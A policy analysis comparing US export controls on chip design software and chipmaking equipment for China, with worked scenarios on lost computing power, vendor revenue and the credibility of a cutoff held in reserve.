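A buyer may find a way around even a perfect chokepoint. Chinese factories use the previous generation of machines, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and print each dense layer in several exposures. If a chip has ten dense layers and each takes three exposures instead of one, every wafer needs 30 passes through a machine instead of ten. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the result as slower, costlier production with far fewer working chips (CNAS, 2025). Even so, China has several hundred DUV machines, and *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) projects that they will be capable of printing millions of high-end logic chips in 2026.

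For the chips China can make today, the fair comparison is therefore between design tools and DUV machines, including their spare parts and service.

### The two levers compared

Supply is concentrated for both design tools and chipmaking equipment. ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography, and its main rival in older lithography machines is Nikon of Japan. Design tools have three large suppliers, but a single vendor dominates some steps, such as timing sign-off and layout checks.

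China would need many years to replace either leading-edge design tools or leading-edge chipmaking equipment. In 2022 Kleinhans thought it highly unlikely that China would have a competitive EUV machine or a complete set of leading-edge design tools by 2030. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) cites experts who expect leading Chinese design tools to be at least another decade away. It also quotes Empyrean's view that asking it to replace Synopsys and Cadence completely was "like coming to carmakers and asking to build rockets".

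Design tools and chipmaking equipment differ more at 7 nanometers. Huawei has linked Chinese design tools on a real project, though it hasn't disclosed the process. China's main lithography supplier remains far behind ASML and Nikon, despite Chinese progress in other factory equipment, according to CSET's *China lags in chip lithography, influential DC think tank says*.

China already has a good deal of both chipmaking equipment and design tools. It has DUV machines, and Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei bought many ten-year licenses for software that can design chips down to 7 nanometers. If Huawei bought them shortly before the US added it to the Entity List in May 2019, they will expire around 2029.

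Design software is far easier to copy than a lithography machine with 100,000 parts, and harder to track. Subsidiaries of CETC, a state-owned Chinese electronics group on US control lists, bought American design tools through distributors, including one in Hong Kong. A lithography machine is too large to move unnoticed and needs the vendor's engineers to install it. But its location doesn't show what it is used to make, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can use the same DUV machine to make AI chips and chips for household products.

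Chipmaking machines also depend more on service than design tools do. A design tool keeps working without help until its license key expires, while a scanner needs new parts for as long as it runs. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* points out that only the German company Zeiss can make the lenses for certain DUV machines.

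Washington needs far more help from allies to cut off chipmaking equipment than to cut off design tools. In 2025 it used letters to stop all three design tool vendors from selling to China, but a full equipment cutoff would need cooperation from at least the Netherlands and Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* warns that the countries in the equipment supply chain differ greatly in their ability to apply export controls.

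Equipment makers also have much more Chinese revenue to lose. China provided about 12% of Synopsys's and Cadence's combined revenue in their 2025 fiscal years, or almost $1.5 billion. American equipment makers get about 40% of their sales from China, according to Reinsch and Junusova, and their market is more than six times as large as the market for design tools.

China could retaliate against either cutoff by restricting minerals. In February 2025, the Carnegie Endowment predicted that each round of mineral controls would probably do more damage than the last. By mid-May, China had stopped exporting rare earths to any country, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

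Such bans also hurt Chinese manufacturers by raising prices in China. War on the Rocks reports that the Chinese price of an important magnet material rose by about 40% in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. An equipment cutoff would still be riskier for the allies, whose companies would have to take part. *Tech War 2.0* (EU Institute for Security Studies, 2025) warns that China now knows it can disrupt European industry with little harm to itself.

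| Test | Design tools | Chipmaking equipment | Stronger lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | Three vendors, near-monopolies in some steps | One EUV maker, two main makers of advanced DUV machines | Equipment, for EUV |
| Time to replace | Around a decade at the leading edge, less at 7 nanometers | Around a decade or more for lithography | Equipment |
| What China holds | Installed tools, some with ten-year software licenses | Several hundred DUV machines | Neither |
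| Copying | Easy for the program, hard for support | Very hard | Equipment |
| Tracking | Hard | Easier, but location doesn't show use | Equipment |
| Need for service | Gradual, greatest on new processes | Constant | Equipment |
| Allied help | Little needed | Essential | Design tools |
| Cost to sellers | About 12% of revenue | About 40% for American firms | Design tools |
| Retaliation | Minerals, merger approvals | Minerals, with more pressure on allies | Design tools, slightly |

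Cutting off chipmaking equipment would do more harm than cutting off design tools, but the US could cut off design tools more easily.

### One AI chip and two cutoffs

Suppose a company in Shanghai is halfway through an 18-month project to design an AI chip for SMIC's 7-nanometer process. SMIC already makes an earlier chip for the company. American vendors need an export license to support such a project, so assume BIS has granted one and the company has a complete set of American design tools, with software keys that expire after a year.

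BIS would more likely have refused the export license, in which case a full cutoff would take little from this company that existing rules don't already deny it. A company designing 28-nanometer chips for washing machines would lose much more, because it can now buy ordinary tools freely. A full cutoff would therefore do most of its additional damage to customers who aren't the main target of US policy.

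If the US cut off the company's tools, the designers would lose updates and support on the first day but could keep working. Nine months later, when they should be finishing the layout, three quarters of their license keys would have expired. They could rush the chip to tapeout, move it to Chinese tools or use unauthorized copies. SMIC would keep making the earlier chip the whole time, since it already has the layout and the masks.

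Chip designers could keep working after an equipment cutoff. SMIC would lose new machines, parts and visits from foreign engineers, but its production lines would keep running. Over the following year, it would use up its stored parts and perhaps take some from idle machines. A design company could finish its chip design on time and then find that SMIC could not supply enough wafers.

| | Full cutoff of design tools | Full cutoff of equipment |
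|---|---|---|
| At once | No updates, support or new keys | No new machines, parts or service |
| After one year | American tools have stopped, and the new chip is late or made with weaker tools | The new design is ready, but the factory can't expand and repairs take longer |
| After three years | The company uses Chinese tools or unauthorized copies, or has left the market | The factory makes far fewer chips than planned, unless Chinese equipment fills the gap |

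A design-tool cutoff would do the most harm after about one year, when a company's license keys have expired and it hasn't yet mastered other tools. By the third year, Chinese tool vendors would have had time to learn from many customers in the same position. The harm from an equipment cutoff, by contrast, would keep growing as long as machines wore out faster than China could repair or replace them.

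### Denying a design or denying volume

A factory can make a million chips from one design, so cutting off design tools reduces China's computing power in a different way than cutting off chipmaking equipment does. Invented but plausible numbers show how much this matters.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 wafers a month, each with room for 90 large chips, and 40% of the chips work. That gives it 432,000 working chips a year. SMIC plans to raise this output by 30% a year, and the company's next chip will be 50% faster than the current one on the same process. If the company has to design the new chip with Chinese tools, that chip will be 10% slower than it would otherwise be. Without foreign equipment, SMIC's output falls by 10% a year.

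The table gives the annual production rate three years later, converted into the number of today's chips that would provide the same computing power.

| | Equivalent of today's chips per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 1.42 million | |
| Design tools cut off, new chip made with Chinese tools | 1.28 million | 10% |
| Design tools cut off, no new chip | 0.95 million | 33% |
| Equipment cut off | 0.47 million | 67% |
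| Both cut off, no new chip | 0.31 million | 78% |

Even if the company never finished another design, the loss would be half that from the equipment cutoff. The equipment cutoff does more damage however fast the machines wear out, because even if it only froze output at today's level, the loss would still be 54%. For the design cutoff to do as much damage, the new chip would have to be three times as fast as the old one, which is a lot to expect from the same manufacturing process.

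The comparison somewhat overstates the value of old chips. A data center that does the same work with a larger number of slower chips needs more electricity and more connections, and some tasks are hard to divide among many chips. Preventing a chip from being designed also matters more when a weapon needs only a few thousand specialized chips, because production volume is no obstacle in that case.

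### Do the two controls reinforce each other?

The US government intended the October 2022 controls to keep China from designing or making its own high-end chips, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

In the example, a design cutoff removes the equivalent of 0.47 million chips a year when SMIC can expand, but only 0.16 million when SMIC has also lost its equipment. A better design is less useful to a company that can make few chips from it. On these figures, each control reduces the effect of the other.

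Equipment controls, however, have also increased China's need for design tools, particularly tools for packaging and stacking. A country that can't shrink its transistors has to get more out of its designs, which requires good tools. One method is to combine several smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* explains that such a package can match chips made with more advanced equipment. Huawei's plan to fold circuits into stacked layers has the same purpose.

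Factories also need design software to correct the patterns on each mask and, when a dense layer requires multiple exposures, to divide it among several masks. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) lists software for factories, separately from tools for designers, among the controls that could slow chip production. SMIC needs several exposures to reach 7 nanometers without EUV, so controls on this software directly reinforce those on chipmaking machines.

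Kleinhans argued in 2022 that equipment controls could also hold back Chinese design tools. If the controls kept Chinese foundries from advancing beyond 14 nanometers, Chinese tool vendors would have to learn newer processes from TSMC or Samsung, and the US could easily prevent that. Those vendors can now learn from SMIC's 7-nanometer process, but the argument still holds for gate-all-around logic, which no Chinese foundry offers.

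### Who favors which lever

Khan, writing for CSET, prioritized controls on equipment, materials and software for chip factories, and treated controls on design tools as a backup in case those failed. Beijing had also invested most heavily in factories, which received 65% of China's early chip subsidies, while designers received 17%.

Most specialists who think the equipment controls have leaked want to repair them, even though SMIC's 7-nanometer chips could suggest that it is time to fall back on controls on design tools. Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, would restrict China's ability to buy and upgrade older lithography machines. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) urged Congress to strengthen the equipment controls. The House committee wants country-wide controls on all machines that can process the large wafers used in modern factories, along with components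 and consumables. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen concluded that "lithography remains the critical chokepoint".

Senator Tom Cotton and Michael McCaul, who later chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to require an export license for any sale of design software to China. Kleinhans, who cites their letter, thought the narrower 2022 control on gate-all-around software would probably be enough if the aim were only to slow Chinese chip design. Kleinhans also suggested that the US could support open-source tools for older chips, which would help American startups and universities without threatening the three vendors' position at the leading edge.

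The FAS memo goes furthest, in a recommendation headed "Weaponizing electronic design automation". The recommendation would let China use the latest tools only on servers in the US, so that American companies could end access at will and learn about the chips Chinese customers were designing. But every Chinese customer would then know that Americans could inspect its designs, and those with the most to hide would leave first. The memo mainly covers chips of 28 nanometers and above, for which older installed tools are often good enough. It also counts only two major suppliers, leaving out Siemens.

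On the other side, the political scientist Douglas Fuller's 2020 paper on equipment and design tools is titled *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face*. In a law journal article, Steinfeld (2025) argues that export controls hamper American companies in the fields where they are strongest and encourage China to invest in technology the US may be unable to control. In June 2025, Yu Han, a marketing director at Empyrean, said the company hoped to use its rivals' difficulties to join the top tier of suppliers, according to TechNode's *China's EDA tool restrictions* (2025).

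Reinsch and Junusova make the most detailed case that controls on design tools are evaded and speed up Chinese substitution. They cite sales through shell companies and a decline in the three vendors' share of the Chinese market from around 90% to between 70% and 80%. They disclose that their sponsors include Applied Materials, a large American equipment maker, and the design software industry's trade association, both of which have an interest in the subject. Even so, they conclude that labor shortages and weak enforcement threaten the US more than Chinese substitution does, so their evidence doesn't support the strongest version of the argument.

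The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors strict controls, replies that China's drive for its own chips began well before the controls (FDD (2025)). Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014. This is a good answer for factories but a weaker one for design tools, which received less than 8% of the early subsidies by Khan's figures. Huawei began working seriously with Phlexing only in 2019, the year it lost its American suppliers. Controls probably did more to create Chinese competition in design software than in factory equipment, where Beijing was already spending heavily.

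### Does lost Chinese revenue weaken American research?

Design tool vendors spend around 35% of their revenue on research, a larger share than any other part of the chip industry, so losing sales in China could slow down the American vendors.

If Synopsys and Cadence lost all their Chinese revenue and kept spending 35% of their remaining revenue on research, they would cut research spending by about $520 million, or 12%. That would hurt, but they could avoid the cut by spending a larger share of their revenue on research.

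Cadence's adjusted operating margin in 2025 was about 45%. If it lost all its Chinese revenue and cut no costs, the margin would still be about 37%, so it could keep every researcher and remain very profitable. Including shares given to employees and some other costs that the adjusted figure leaves out would lower the margin. Synopsys is less able to absorb such a loss because it borrowed heavily to buy Ansys, but its net income in the quarter to July 2026 equaled two thirds of its Chinese revenue for all of fiscal 2025.

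Events in 2025 don't show much harm to research either. Cadence easily made up for its lost sales. Synopsys announced it would cut 10% of its workforce, but China was only one of its problems.

The argument is stronger for equipment makers. A company that gets 40% of its sales from China would find it much harder to protect its research budget if it lost those sales. It would recover some of them, because factories elsewhere would need machines to make the chips that Chinese factories couldn't. Khan makes this point about chip production and adds that it applies less to custom design. If a Chinese company gives up on a chip, a designer in California won't necessarily develop one to replace it.

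Cutting off China's access to design tools would probably do more to increase research in China than to reduce it in the US. Reinsch and Junusova put annual research spending at about $270 million for Chinese tool companies and $4.6 billion worldwide. If Chinese vendors captured half of the $1.5 billion that Synopsys and Cadence would lose, and spent 35% of it on research, their research budget would almost double.

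### A cutoff held in reserve

The main argument for selling China ordinary design tools while keeping the power to cut off sales is that controls weaken as customers adapt to them, while a threat can remain effective as long as customers don't prepare for it. Khan's backup option and the FAS plan for hosted tools both depend on this argument. Khan also proposed offering to relax export controls in negotiations over Chinese subsidies, so the idea of using them as a bargaining chip predates 2025.

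The threat of a cutoff gives the US leverage only if Beijing believes it, but Chinese chip designers who also believe it have a reason to buy Chinese tools as a backup, which weakens the threat. Suppose a company would lose $100 million if its American tools were cut off, and could avoid half that loss by spending $3 million a year on Chinese tools. The backup is worth buying once the company thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 6% a year. The US imposed a cutoff in May 2025 and threatened another that October, so few Chinese companies can now put the chance that low.

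Many customers seem to have stocked up on American tools instead of switching. Stockpiling also weakens the threat of a cutoff, because a customer with several years of license keys can withstand one for longer.

In 2025, the US stopped all three vendors within a week but gave up the restrictions within six weeks. At the same time, it restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics that, as CSIS notes, has no clear connection with national security. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* notes that the deal brought export rules, normally a security matter, into trade negotiations. Reinsch and Junusova expect Beijing to ask for more, perhaps including relief from the limits on ASML's machines.

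Withdrawing the restrictions may not have weakened the US as a negotiator, because a threat works only if the other side expects relief when it complies. The reversal did more damage to the credibility of controls meant to be permanent. If Washington now announced a cutoff for military reasons, Beijing would have reason to ask what concession would end it, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have reason to wait before joining.

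The threat would be more credible if the US tied it to a specific act, such as an attack on Taiwan, and did not raise it in every tariff dispute. The US would also need another source of rare earths, since China could otherwise respond as it did in 2025. For ordinary chips, the threat may already be weakening as Chinese tools improve. It should remain effective longest for gate-all-around designs, but the US already controls exports of that software, so it has little left to threaten there.
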